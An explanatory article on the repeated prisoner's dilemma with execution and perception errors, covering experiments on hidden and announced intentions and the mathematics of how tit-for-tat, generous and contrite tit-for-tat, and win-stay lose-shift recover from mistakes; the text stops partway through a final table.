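# Action Noise and Hidden Intentions in Repeated Games: Experiments with Humans and Learning Agents

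## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors. If the same pair plays repeatedly, each player can base the next move on what the partner did before, which can give both a reason to cooperate. In the noisy version of the repeated game, the computer occasionally carries out the opposite of the move a player chose, and the partner sees the result but not the choice. This kind of uncertainty is common outside the laboratory. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber give the example of someone who says she was too sick to help, and who may or may not be telling the truth. Two later studies used the basic design of their experiment.

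### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was pursuing game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker devised the prison story to explain their idea to psychologists. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing is defecting.

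Four letters stand for the payoffs. Two cooperators each earn R, the reward, and two defectors each earn P, the punishment. A lone defector earns T, the temptation, while the cooperator facing that defector earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common example sets them at 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the player's own payoff written first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
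|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player earns 5 by defecting (T) and 3 by cooperating (R). Against a defector, a player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating (S). Defecting therefore earns more in either case, but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Writers on the repeated game usually add that R should be at least half of T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. In this example, R is 3 and half of T + S is 2.5.

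Fudenberg and colleagues used a simpler form of the game, in which cooperating means paying a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and defecting means doing nothing. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, whereas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The benefit-cost ratio b/c alone therefore measures how much cooperation is worth. The experimenters held c at 2 points and set b at 3, 4, 5 or 8, which gives ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4.

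### What repetition adds

After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Otherwise the game ends and each meets a new partner. These experiments use δ = 7/8, so a game lasts eight rounds on average and players never know that a round is the last. If they knew, they would not expect their choices in that round to be rewarded or punished later.

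A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any possible history of play. One of the harshest that still begins with cooperation is Grim: cooperate until either player defects, then defect for ever. Suppose for the moment that there are no errors and that the partner plays Grim. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) over the whole game in expectation. Defecting now earns T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

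δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 1/2. In the benefit-cost form, it is c/b. Even at the lowest of the four benefit-cost ratios, where c/b is 2/3, δ = 7/8 is well above the threshold.

In that case, two players who both use Grim are in a cooperative equilibrium, meaning that their strategies start by cooperating and neither player gains by switching strategies alone. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, for any δ. So although the folk theorems, the general results on repeated games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, they do not predict that players will do so.

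### One round with noise

The error rate ε is the probability that the game carries out the opposite of the move a player chose. Fudenberg and colleagues set it at 1/8 in their main treatments and at 1/16 or 0 in the controls, and told the players the rate.

Suppose two players, Ana and Ben, both choose to cooperate, with b = 8 and c = 2. Ben's move goes through, but the computer changes Ana's to a defection, so Ana earns 8 points and Ben loses 2. Ana learns that her move was changed, but Ben learns only that she defected and can't tell whether she meant to. The computer also sometimes changes a defection to cooperation, in which case Ben receives a benefit that Ana didn't mean to give him.

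Errors are common at an error rate of 1/8. When two players both try to cooperate, both succeed in 49 out of 64 rounds on average. They complete eight rounds without an error only about 12% of the time.

Ana's accident is an execution error because she actually made the wrong move, both players saw it, and it determined both payoffs. In a perception error, Ana's cooperation takes effect and Ben gets his benefit, but he sees a defection. An experimenter who wants perception errors has to hide each round's payoffs from Ben, since otherwise he could infer Ana's actual move from his own earnings. Ana knows why Ben might retaliate after an execution error, but after a perception error she believes the round went well, so his retaliation surprises her.

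Game theorists make a related distinction between public monitoring, where both players see the same noisy signal of past moves, and private monitoring, where each sees a signal that the other does not. Monitoring remains public with the execution errors that Fudenberg and colleagues study, because Ana and Ben agree about which moves took effect, even though neither knows what the other had chosen. Perception errors usually make monitoring private, so the players can disagree about who defected first.

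### Hidden, shown and announced intentions

Experimenters can keep the error rate fixed and vary what the partner learns about the intended move. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, intentions were hidden, so Ben saw only the move that took effect. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) added a treatment with shown intentions, in which he also saw the move Ana chose. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players announced their intentions. Ana sent one of two messages along with her move, in effect "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The message always arrived intact, did not affect payoffs, and could be a lie. She had to send it before she knew whether chance would alter her move, so it could not be an excuse made up afterwards.

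| Ana chooses | Move that takes effect | Ben sees, if hidden | Ben sees, if shown | Ben sees, if announced honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperation | Cooperation, chosen | Cooperation, "I chose to cooperate" |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defection | Defection, by accident | Defection, "I chose to cooperate" |
| Defect | Defect | Defection | Defection, chosen | Defection, "I chose to defect" |
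| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperation | Cooperation, by accident | Cooperation, "I chose to defect" |

When intentions are hidden, Ben sees the same thing in both rows where a defection takes effect. Honest announcements let him tell the two apart, but he can't do so if a deliberate defector claims to have meant to cooperate. Arechar and colleagues note that adding such messages does not change the set of pure-strategy equilibria (those in which players do not randomise). If players rarely lie, and expect others rarely to lie, the game is close to one in which intentions are shown.

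Noise changes the incentives within a single round very little, but it reduces what players can learn from each other's moves. With b = 8, c = 2 and ε = 1/8, two players who both choose cooperation earn 5.25 points each on average instead of 6. Two who both choose defection earn 0.75 instead of 0, because they sometimes cooperate by accident. Choosing cooperation over defection lowers a player's own expected payoff by 1.5 points rather than 2 and raises the partner's by 6 rather than 8. Noise multiplies both effects by 1 − 2ε, so the benefit-cost ratio is still 4.

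A calculation with the lowest ratio shows this. Let b = 3, c = 2, ε = 1/8 and δ = 7/8, and let both players use Grim. If intentions are hidden, the players can react only to realised moves. In each round, at least one cooperative move misfires with probability 15/64, which sends both players into permanent defection. Cooperation then lasts about three rounds out of an expected eight, and each player can expect about 3.3 points from the whole game. Someone who always defects against a Grim player can expect more, about 3.5 points. If intentions are shown, both players can apply Grim to chosen moves and disregard accidents. Cooperation then lasts for the whole game and earns each player an expected 7 points, compared with 3.25 for always defecting. Rand and colleagues report that always defecting is the only equilibrium at this ratio when intentions are hidden, and that cooperative equilibria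 exist when they are shown.

### Five strategies

Grim is a poor fit for a world with accidents, and most work on noise concerns milder rules.

A player using tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last realised move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod describes TFT as a strategy of simple reciprocity. Several of the rules for noisy games are versions of TFT modified to fix its weaknesses.

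Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is tit-for-tat except that the player still cooperates with a fixed probability q after the partner defects. It becomes plain tit-for-tat when q = 0 and unconditional cooperation when q = 1.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts the partner's punishment without retaliating. The rule works only if players know when they have defected by accident, as they did in Fudenberg and colleagues' study.

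A player using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. This means the player repeats their last move after earning R or T and changes it after earning P or S. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund call the strategy Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), and Fudenberg and colleagues call it perfect tit-for-tat.

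Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) players defect only after their partner defects twice in a row. They therefore don't retaliate against a single defection, whether it was accidental or deliberate. A partner can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, as long as no accident breaks the pattern.

### Leniency and forgiveness

In a survey after the experiment, many of Fudenberg and colleagues' players said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt on the first defection and defected themselves only after two or three. The researchers call continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection leniency. Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after having punished a partner. A strategy can have either property without the other.

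Suppose the partner's realised moves over eight rounds are C D C C D D C C, where C is cooperation and D is defection, and the player's own moves are all carried out as chosen. The table includes tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats, Grim and a lenient version of Grim, which defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which at least one player defected.

| Strategy | Replies in rounds 1 to 8 | Lenient? | Forgiving? |
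|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | C C D D D D D D | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C D D C | No | Yes |
| Lenient Grim | C C C C C C D D | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C D C | Yes | Yes |

Round 3 tests leniency because it follows the partner's first defection. Round 8 tests forgiveness. In round 7, all four players are punishing while the partner has gone back to cooperating, and only the tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats players cooperate again in round 8.

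Leniency also requires memory. A player who looks only at the last round, and always responds to it in the same way, cannot tell a first defection from a second, and so either punishes both or lets both pass. Generous tit-for-tat does not need to count defections because it overlooks some of them at random.

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency and forgiveness separately. For leniency, they counted how often players cooperated in the round immediately after a partner's first defection. For forgiveness, they looked at players who had started by cooperating, had then faced a defection and were now defecting themselves, and counted how often these players returned to cooperation in the next round.

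### Jervis's two models of conflict

States, too, have long had to decide whether to let a hostile act pass. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposed answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, two states that could settle their differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to protect itself, the threats confirm the other's fears, and the conflict grows. In the deterrence model, the danger is an aggressor who underestimates others' willingness to fight and takes their concessions for weakness. (Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"; "deterrence model" is a later label, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.) The two models lead to opposite advice, to conciliate in the first case and stand firm in the second. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988)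 argues that their supporters disagree less about theory than about what the adversary intends.

Adding noise to the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes that dispute simple enough to study. A partner who sees only the action, not the choice behind it, cannot tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. Punishing an accidental defection may start a retaliation spiral, a run of defections, each in retaliation for the one before, although neither player intended the first. Conflict between players who would both prefer peace but misread each other is a spiral failure. Overlooking a deliberate defection may invite another, and conflict that arises because one player would exploit a partner who does not punish is a deterrence failure.

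A record of mounting hostility does not show whether misperception or incompatible goals caused it. Jervis gives the example of Japan and the United States, which answered each other's moves with increasingly harsh ones from the 1930s until Pearl Harbor. Misperceptions were common, but in his view the escalation largely revealed goals that were already incompatible. He also warned that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. Experimenters have an advantage over historians here because the computer records both the move each player chose and the move that took effect.

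## How one mistaken defection becomes a run of retaliation

Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat. Without errors, they would cooperate for the whole game. But in round 3 the computer changes Ana's cooperation to a defection. In round 4 Ben copies that defection, while Ana copies his cooperation from round 3. In round 5 Ana copies his defection and Ben copies her cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until the computer changes another move.

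The table shows their moves over nine rounds, first with only one error and then with a second error in round 7. Bold letters mark the moves that the computer changed.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No second error:* Ana | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| *Ana's defection misfires:* Ana | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | **C** | C | C |
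| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C |
| *Ben's cooperation misfires:* Ana | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Ben | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

In round 7, Ana intends to retaliate and Ben intends to cooperate. If the computer changes Ana's move, both cooperate, and because each copies the other's last move, both intend to cooperate in round 8. If it changes Ben's move instead, both defect and intend to defect again in the next round.

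With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who take turns defecting earn 2.5 points a round on average, only half a point less than if both cooperated. If both defect, each earns 1 point. The loss from taking turns is larger when cooperation is worth more. With b = 8 and c = 2, it halves each player's average earnings from 6 points a round to 3.

### Echoes

Axelrod called this pattern an "unending echo of alternating defections" in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Later formal work, such as *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), also calls it TFT retaliation.

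Axelrod's most detailed example started with a deliberate defection. JOSS, a program entered in his first computer tournament, played tit-for-tat except that it defected 10% of the time after its partner had cooperated. In a 200-move game against tit-for-tat, it first did this on move 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. On move 25, when tit-for-tat was already due to defect, JOSS made another unprovoked defection. After that, both programs defected on every move until the end of the game. Tit-for-tat finished with 236 points and JOSS with 241, while full cooperation would have earned each 600.

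Axelrod described the two defections as starting two separate echoes, and the same idea explains Ana and Ben's game. Their moves form two independent sequences, one made up of Ana's moves in odd rounds and Ben's in even rounds, and the other of the remaining moves. An error switches one sequence from cooperation to defection or back, and the players keep copying the new move until another error hits that sequence. If both sequences are cooperative, both players cooperate. If one is defection, they take turns defecting, and if both are, both players defect every round until the next error.

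The next error is equally likely to hit the thread of cooperation or the thread of defection, so it has an even chance of turning the echo into mutual defection or ending it and restoring cooperation. JOSS's echoes with tit-for-tat could not end this way, because JOSS's unprovoked moves were all defections and it never cooperated straight after a partner's defection.

The alternation depends on the players moving at the same time. If Ana and Ben took turns, each copying the other's latest move, a single error would make every later move a defection until another error restored cooperation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studies the turn-taking game, also reports that tit-for-tat players can return to cooperation only through another mistake.

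### The four-state Markov chain

After any round, Ana and Ben are in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, with Ana's move written first. Tit-for-tat players look only at the last round, so the current state alone determines the probability of each next state, which makes the sequence of states a Markov chain.

To build errors into such a chain, *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) replaces p, the probability that a player means to cooperate, with (1 − 2ε)p + ε. A tit-for-tat player has p = 1 after the partner cooperates and p = 0 after the partner defects. The player's realised move is therefore cooperation with probability 1 − ε in the first case and ε in the second. Multiplying the two players' probabilities gives the full table:

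| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each row has to add up to 1, because the players must end up somewhere. In this table each column adds up to 1 as well:

(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 1.

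If a large number of tit-for-tat pairs are split equally among the four states, the share in CC after the next round is a quarter of the sum of the CC column. That column sums to 1, so the share is again a quarter. The same holds for the other three columns, so the uniform distribution stays the same from one round to the next.

It is also the only distribution that does so. For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, every entry in the table is positive, so a pair can move from any state to any other in a single round. The effect of the starting point therefore fades. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017), which uses the same kind of four-state chain, also notes that, with errors, initial states do not matter in the long run. Without errors they do matter, because a pair that starts in CC stays there, while a pair that starts in CD alternates for ever.

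So in the long run each player cooperates half the time, although both follow a rule that starts with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would average the same, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also makes.

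### How fast cooperation falls

ε affects the speed of the decline but not the long-run figure. That speed can be found by following one thread, which starts with a player who intends to cooperate. The computer has one chance to change the move in each round, starting with the first. The move in round t is a cooperation if the number of changes through round t is even.

Let x_t be the probability of cooperation in round t. A cooperation in that round comes either from a cooperation that the next player copied correctly or from a defection that the computer reversed:

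x_t = (1 − ε)x_(t−1) + ε(1 − x_(t−1)).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives x_t − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(x_(t−1) − ½). The distance from one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε in every round. Both players mean to cooperate at the start, which is equivalent to setting x_0 = 1, so

x_t = (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2.

With ε = 1/8, the factor is 3/4. Cooperation is 87.5% in round 1, 78% in round 2, 66% in round 4 and about 55% in round 8. Because the threads are independent, in round 8 both players cooperate about 30% of the time, both defect about 20% of the time, and exactly one cooperates about half the time.

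Fudenberg and colleagues' games ended at random, so early rounds count for more because they are more likely to be played. With a 7/8 chance of another round (δ = 7/8), two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in about 64% of all rounds. At b = 8 and c = 2, each would earn about 3.8 points a round, compared with 5.25 for two players who always chose to cooperate. Both pairs face the same noise, so the gap comes entirely from retaliation. If tit-for-tat players could see and copy each other's chosen moves, an accident would affect only the round where it happened, and cooperation would stay at 87.5%.

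### Rarer errors, longer echoes

Reducing the error rate makes a first accident less likely, but it also removes the accidents that could end an echo. A round passes without any error with probability (1 − ε)². The pattern that begins with one error therefore lasts, on average,

1/(1 − (1 − ε)²)

rounds before the next. (If the computer changes both moves in the same round of an alternation, the alternation continues, with one round repeated.)

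| Error rate | Average rounds until the next error | Cooperation in round 8 | In round 50 | In round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 4.3 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/16 | 8.3 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 93% | 68% | 51% |

A pair usually takes longer than a single wait to return to mutual cooperation, since the next error may make matters worse. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation. It leaves that state as often as it returns, so the average absence is three times as long as the average stay. The average absence lasts about 13 rounds at an error rate of 1/8 and about 150 at 0.01.

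*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) gives the general version of this result: when the error rate ε is small, players with finite memories need on the order of 1/ε rounds to escape a loop.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply even when the noise level is arbitrarily low. Its long-run average is 3 points a round with no errors and 2.25 with any error rate above zero. But this sudden drop occurs only in the long run. With an error rate of 0.01, about 85% of eight-round games have no errors, and cooperation is still 93% in the last round. The drop is therefore a serious problem for relationships that last much longer than the usual gap between errors. In a short game, the few pairs that do have an error will probably finish before a second error can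 restore cooperation.

### An unconditional cooperator and a pair of Grim players

An echo occurs only if both players retaliate. Suppose Ana plays tit-for-tat and Ben always cooperates. If Ana defects by accident, Ben still cooperates, and she copies him in the next round. If Ben defects by accident, Ana defects in the next round, but Ben is cooperating again by then, so she defects only once. Barring another error, the defections end within two rounds.

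With ε = 1/8, Ben actually cooperates 87.5% of the time. Ana cooperates 78% of the time from the second round on, because either his error or her own can make her defect. These rates never decline, because Ben intends to cooperate in every round, whatever Ana did in the previous one.

Under this arrangement, in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ana averages about 3.04 points a round and Ben about 2.57. Two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 each. In a long game against tit-for-tat players, Ben would therefore do better by never retaliating than by playing tit-for-tat himself. This advantage doesn't hold against a partner who would exploit him, which is why remedies for echoes usually keep some retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three remedies: generosity, contrition and the win-stay, lose-shift rule.

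By contrast, the first error permanently ends intentional cooperation between grim players. At ε = 1/8, that error comes in round 4.3 on average. Later errors occasionally produce cooperation, but neither player responds to it. The probability of cooperation falls to about 24% in round 8, less than half the tit-for-tat figure, and eventually approaches ε because players then cooperate only by accident.

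Lower noise delays this outcome without changing it. At an error rate of 0.01, two Grim players play about 50 rounds before the first error, almost exactly as many as two tit-for-tat players. In the long run, the Grim players earn about 1.03 points a round and the tit-for-tat players 2.25.

Once two Grim players have both started defecting, they are hard to distinguish from two players who never meant to cooperate. Both pairs choose to defect in every round, so even a record of chosen moves looks the same unless it includes the rounds before the Grim players started defecting. Tit-for-tat players in mutual defection are easier to recognise. When the computer changes one player's defection to cooperation, the other chooses to cooperate in the next round, which an unconditional defector would not do.

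### Disputes over who began

So far the errors have been in execution, so Ana and Ben both know that her defection in round 3 came before his.

Now suppose Ana's cooperation in round 3 takes effect, but Ben sees it as a defection. There are no other errors, and neither player learns the payoffs until the game ends.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's actual move | C | C | C | C | D | C |
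| Ana's move as Ben sees it | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| Ben's actual move, which Ana sees correctly | C | C | C | D | C | D |

From Ben's point of view, Ana defected in round 3 and he punished her in round 4. Ana knows that she cooperated in round 3, so to her, Ben's defection in round 4 is the first of the game and hers in round 5 is the punishment. Each believes the other defected first, and both have followed tit-for-tat correctly given the evidence they had.

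A tit-for-tat player who misreads a cooperation and defects makes the same move as one who reads it correctly and defects by accident. The same four-state table therefore applies if ε is the chance that a player misreads the partner's last move. The only difference is that there is no move to misread before round 1, so cooperation starts at 100% and the decline runs one round later. In the long run, cooperation again reaches one half.

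Axelrod tested this kind of error by rerunning his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each choice. For tit-for-tat, a single misperception set off a long run of retaliation, which another misperception could often end. Between two tit-for-tat players, the second misperception restores cooperation about half the time and otherwise leads to mutual defection.

*Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, a simulation study in which simple programs evolve together, found that perception errors reduced the programs' success more than execution errors did. Both kinds are equally harmful to a pair of tit-for-tat players in the long run, so the difference must depend on the other rules that players use. Contrite tit-for-tat, for example, can recover from Ana's execution error but not from Ben's perception error, because she has nothing to be contrite about and he doesn't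 know he made a mistake.

Axelrod imagined a similar problem between military alliances, in which the Soviet Union partly mobilises and NATO raises its readiness in reply. He wrote that the Soviet leaders could stop the echo by recognising NATO's move as a reply, but that they might not see it that way. He also pointed to feuds between families in Albania and the Middle East, which can go on for decades, long enough for the first injury to be forgotten. Ana and Ben's quarrel is only a few rounds old. If they compared their accounts of it, they would find that they disagree about round 3, but neither could prove to the other what had happened without the computer's record.

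## Strategies that recover from errors

Ana and Ben could end their quarrel without agreeing on who started it if one of them left a defection unpunished. But a partner who notices this may start defecting on purpose. Generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and win-stay, lose-shift all recover from a single execution error, but they differ in how much a partner can exploit them.

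### Generous tit-for-tat

Suppose Ana defects by accident and both players use generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). Ben overlooks her defection with probability q. If he retaliates, Ana overlooks his retaliation with the same probability, and so on. With q = 1/3 and no further errors, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before one of them overlooks a defection. Neither player needs to know what went wrong or remember anything except the partner's last move.

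*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes rules of this kind with two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Always defecting is (0, 0), tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and GTFT is (1, q). Execution errors change these to

p1 = 1 − ε and p2 = ε + q(1 − 2ε).

Let x be the long-run share of cooperative moves between two GTFT players. A cooperative move follows either a cooperation, with probability p1, or a defection, with probability p2, so x = p1x + p2(1 − x). Solving for x gives

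x = p2/(1 − p1 + p2).

At ε = 0.05 and q = 1/3, p1 is 0.95 and p2 is 0.35, so the players cooperate 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two tit-for-tat players.

GTFT also avoids the sudden drop that Molander found in tit-for-tat. For any fixed q above zero, cooperation approaches 100% as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.01, it is 97% with q = 1/3 and about 92% with q = 0.1.

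Perception errors do slightly less damage. If Ben misreads a cooperation as a defection, he still cooperates a third of the time, and in those cases his mistake has no effect. At the same values of ε and q, two GTFT players cooperate about 92% of the time.

All this argues for a high q, but a partner can exploit too much generosity. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, trace GTFT to Molander's 1985 paper and to Nowak and Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). Molander argued that some unconditional generosity could repair tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. In a very long game with rare errors, the largest safe value is

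q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way to exploit a GTFT player. Suppose Ben uses GTFT and Ana wants to earn more than R, the payoff from steady cooperation. Because Ben reacts only to her last move, she has two plans worth considering.

If she defects in every round, Ben cooperates with probability q each time, so her average payoff is qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), the term on the right.

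Or she could alternate between defecting and cooperating. Whenever she defects, Ben is replying to her cooperation in the previous round, so he cooperates and she earns T. Whenever she cooperates, he is replying to her defection, so she earns R with probability q and S otherwise. Her average is [T + qR + (1 − q)S]/2, which is no more than R if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). This bound is the term on the left.

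With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ben could set q as high as 1/2 if constant defection were the only threat. Alternation lowers the limit to 1/3, the value Boerlijst and colleagues use.

In the benefit-cost form, both terms equal 1 − c/b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out that total payoffs in this form depend only on how often each player cooperates, not when. Ana therefore gains nothing by spacing out her defections. The limit rises with the benefit-cost ratio, from 1/3 at a ratio of 1.5 to 3/4 at a ratio of 4.

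When q is exactly at this limit, Ana has no incentive either to defect or to cooperate. In the benefit-cost game, this makes GTFT what Boerlijst and colleagues call an equalizer, a strategy against which every partner earns the same long-run average. "Safe" also describes only Ana's incentives, not Ben's payoff. With b = 8, c = 2 and q = 3/4, Ana averages 6 points a round whether she cooperates or always defects, but Ben loses 1.5 points a round if she always defects.

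Shorter games leave less room for generosity. According to *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, a constant defector averages (1 − δ + δq)b against GTFT, because the first defection always meets a cooperation. Comparing this with b − c gives a limit of 1 − c/(δb). Execution errors lower it further, to

1 − c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b),

because Ben's reply then depends less on what Ana did. With the 7/8 continuation probability and 1/8 error rate from the human experiments, the limit is about 0.62 at a benefit-cost ratio of 4, 0.39 at 2.5 and 0.24 at 2. At 1.5 it is negative, so even plain tit-for-tat, with q = 0, does not make cooperation worthwhile. This fits Rand and colleagues' report that always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio when intentions are hidden.

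The largest safe q is not necessarily the best one for keeping defectors out. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* examines a different kind of disturbance, crosstalk, in which what happens with one partner affects how a player treats another. It identifies the q that gives a population the largest payoff advantage over a single constant defector. Without crosstalk, this was q = 0. As crosstalk increased, the best q first rose and then fell, because a population with more crosstalk needs some generosity but is also less able to single out the defector.

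### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite tit-for-tat lets Ana act on her knowledge that a defection was an accident, without having to convince Ben. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the rule in 1986, and *Co-operation and limited rationality*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains his reasoning.

Both players start in good standing. The rule is to defect only if you are in good standing and your partner is not. Players lose good standing if they defect when the rule tells them to cooperate, and regain it by cooperating once. In the table, the computer changes Ana's move in round 2.

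| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's move | C | **D** | C | C |
| Ana's standing afterwards | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Ben's move | C | C | D | C |
| Ben's standing afterwards | Good | Good | Good | Good |

Ben keeps his good standing when he defects in round 3, because the rule required it. Ana therefore has no reason to retaliate in round 4. If the computer changes her cooperation to defection in round 3 as well, she stays in bad standing, and Ben keeps punishing her until one of her cooperative moves goes through.

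Sugden regarded the punishment as a form of reparation. With b = 8 and c = 2, Ben loses 8 points from Ana's accident and saves 2 in his free round of defection, so she compensates him only partly. Players could demand two or three rounds instead. Sugden thought the number was a matter of convention, within limits. Reparations that are too light do not deter deliberate defection, and if they are too heavy, a player who has made a mistake may prefer to give up on good standing and keep defecting.

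Accepting punishment is also in Ana's own interest. Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat and has just retaliated for her accidental defection. If Ana also plays plain tit-for-tat, she copies his defection and the alternating retaliation continues. She would earn more by cooperating, because the two would soon return to mutual cooperation.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Without mistakes, some situations never arise, so an alternative that differs only in those situations does equally well. With mistakes, every situation arises sooner or later, and a strategy can be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Boyd found that a modified version of tit-for-tat has this property,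 but so does always defecting, so mistakes do not guarantee cooperation.

A constant defector exploits a contrite player only once, in the first round. After that, the defector stays in bad standing, and the contrite player keeps defecting without losing good standing. A player who defects deliberately and then makes reparation ends up worse off if δb is greater than c, because the player saves c now but loses b in the next round. Ben never has to decide whether Ana defected on purpose, since she owes him the same reparation either way.

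Most accidents between two contrite players lead to only one further defection. Allowing for occasional errors during a punishment, the players cooperate 1/(1 + 2ε) of the time in the long run, or about 91% at ε = 0.05. But a player's contrition repairs only their own accidents. If Ana is contrite and Ben plays plain tit-for-tat, her accident leads to one round of punishment, but his starts an echo because he retaliates when she punishes him.

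Standing also fails if the players disagree about it. The only error in the next table is in round 2, when Ana cooperates but Ben sees a defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's actual move | C | C | C | D | C |
| Ben's actual move | C | C | D | C | D |
| Who is in bad standing, according to Ana | No one | No one | Ben | No one | Ben |
| Who is in bad standing, according to Ben | No one | Ana | No one | Ana | No one |

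After round 2, Ben believes he is owed a round of reparation, while Ana believes they are both in good standing. They then alternate as two tit-for-tat players would, each waiting for the other to be contrite.

The problem is that Ana does not see the false report of a defection. If she did, she would count herself in bad standing and accept the punishment, even though she had actually cooperated. Checking recent moves would not always resolve the disagreement. Boerlijst and colleagues note that in a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started it is in bad standing, and no fixed number of past rounds is always enough to identify that player.

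### Win-stay, lose-shift

Players using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) respond only to whether the two moves in the last round matched, so they do not need to know who defected first. The table shows what happens between two such players when Ana chooses to cooperate in round 2 but either the computer changes her move to defection (an execution error) or Ben misreads it as defection (a perception error).

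| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Execution error:* Ana | C | **D** | D | C | C |
| Ben | C | C | D | C | C |
| *Perception error:* Ana | C | C | C | D | C |
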